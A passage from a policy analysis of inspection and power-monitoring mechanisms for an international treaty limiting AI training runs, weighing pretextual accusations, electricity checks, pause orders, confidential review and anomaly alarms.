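The result changes if B is a smaller country and both powers agree to the inspection. A would not need a spy on the inspection team, because the draft would require the secretariat to send A the findings about the laboratory.

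**The secretariat.** Suppose the laboratory's electricity connection can carry no more than 2 MW. The 5,000 chips in A's accusation need 5 MW, so the secretariat could reject the claim once it had the electricity company's records and had ruled out a large generator on the site. This check would expose the pretext faster than any of the others, without revealing anything about the laboratory's models.

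A could avoid this by making a smaller claim. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container and draw about 100 kilowatts, as much power as any large laboratory might use for other things. But 100 chips is still six times the number a state may keep undeclared. The secretariat can test A's claim this way only if A commits to a size, and it can refute a large claim more easily than a small one.

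At the cold store, the secretariat would see an electrical load that could come from either freezers or chips. A fast meter on the supply cable could probably tell them apart within minutes, because freezers wouldn't be expected to match the pattern in which power use rises and falls during training. But the electricity company is in B's territory. If it warned B that somebody wanted to fit a meter, B could pause the run until the inspectors had gone.

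Where the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues list steps a secretariat could take in order, starting with questions and a closer investigation. In extreme cases, it could demand that the accused state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for declared chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A pause would stop work at the laboratory but not the run in the cold store, because B denies that the site exists. The weeks of lost work might benefit A's companies more than anything the inspectors saw. The power to order a pause would therefore need stronger protection against pretexts than the power to inspect.

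If inspectors reached the cold store in time, a majority of governments could find B in breach from the chips, without reading the intercepted message. If inspectors came too late, A's case would depend on evidence it refused to show, and A should not expect a finding in its favor.

Members could collectively refuse to find against B, but only after inspectors had entered the laboratory and the damage had been done. A could also keep repeating the charge, as Russia did over the Ukrainian laboratories.

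Having to pay a share of the inspection's cost as a penalty might not deter A from making a pretextual accusation, because an AI laboratory's methods could be worth far more to a rival. An accuser with good grounds has more to fear from the penalty, because B can erase the files and make the accusation look like a lie.

**Confidential review** is the only check that examines the quality of A's evidence, which is where the two versions differ. Reviewers who saw the original message would probably reject A's stretched reading of it. They might still accept a well-made forgery, or a mistaken claim from an honest source.

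Reviewing the request before B hears of it would avoid warning B. Scher suggests one version of this, in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approves search warrants. But the run would continue during the review, and if the review took two weeks, B's chips would do another six times the permitted amount of training.

### Could an alarm replace the accuser?

Under the Uppsala researchers' proposal, unusual monitoring data could trigger an inspection, so nobody would have to take A's word. Kimpson and colleagues' results give some idea of how well one such alarm could work.

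A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce nearly three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre, and almost 2,900 across 1,000 of them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines the readings over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, it raised three false alarms.

That figure assumes that lawful work looks like the lawful work in the simulation, and some of it may not. Servers that process large batches of requests can follow a rhythm much like that of training, and so can some programs that have nothing to do with AI. A data centre that did such work every night could set off the alarm every night. The meter also cannot measure how large a training run is, so it could not by itself distinguish a prohibited run from a smaller one that the treaty allows.

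Inspectors could learn to ignore each site's usual false alarms, but an operator who knew what they ignored could disguise a prohibited run as a false alarm. A could also trigger a false alarm deliberately. If B's company rents out computing power, a customer working for A could send it requests in regular bursts until the alarm went off. A would get its inspection without accusing anyone, so there would be no request for a council to reject and no accuser to penalise.

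Alarms based on power use would also need regular adjustment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that the computing chips can do with a given amount of electricity grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, an alarm set to catch 5,000 of today's chips would miss a site with about four times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep agreeing to lower the threshold, and each time more ordinary buildings would exceed it.

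The largest gap is in places that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding a data centre, others cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is at least twice the size of the cold store. Meters on declared data centres would not detect a hidden one.

An alarm system would therefore be most useful to the laboratory if its declared chips already had meters. The company could point to months of readings with no sign of a large training run, and A would have to explain why the meters had not detected it. The cold store has no meters, so A's informant might still be the only reason anyone looked there.
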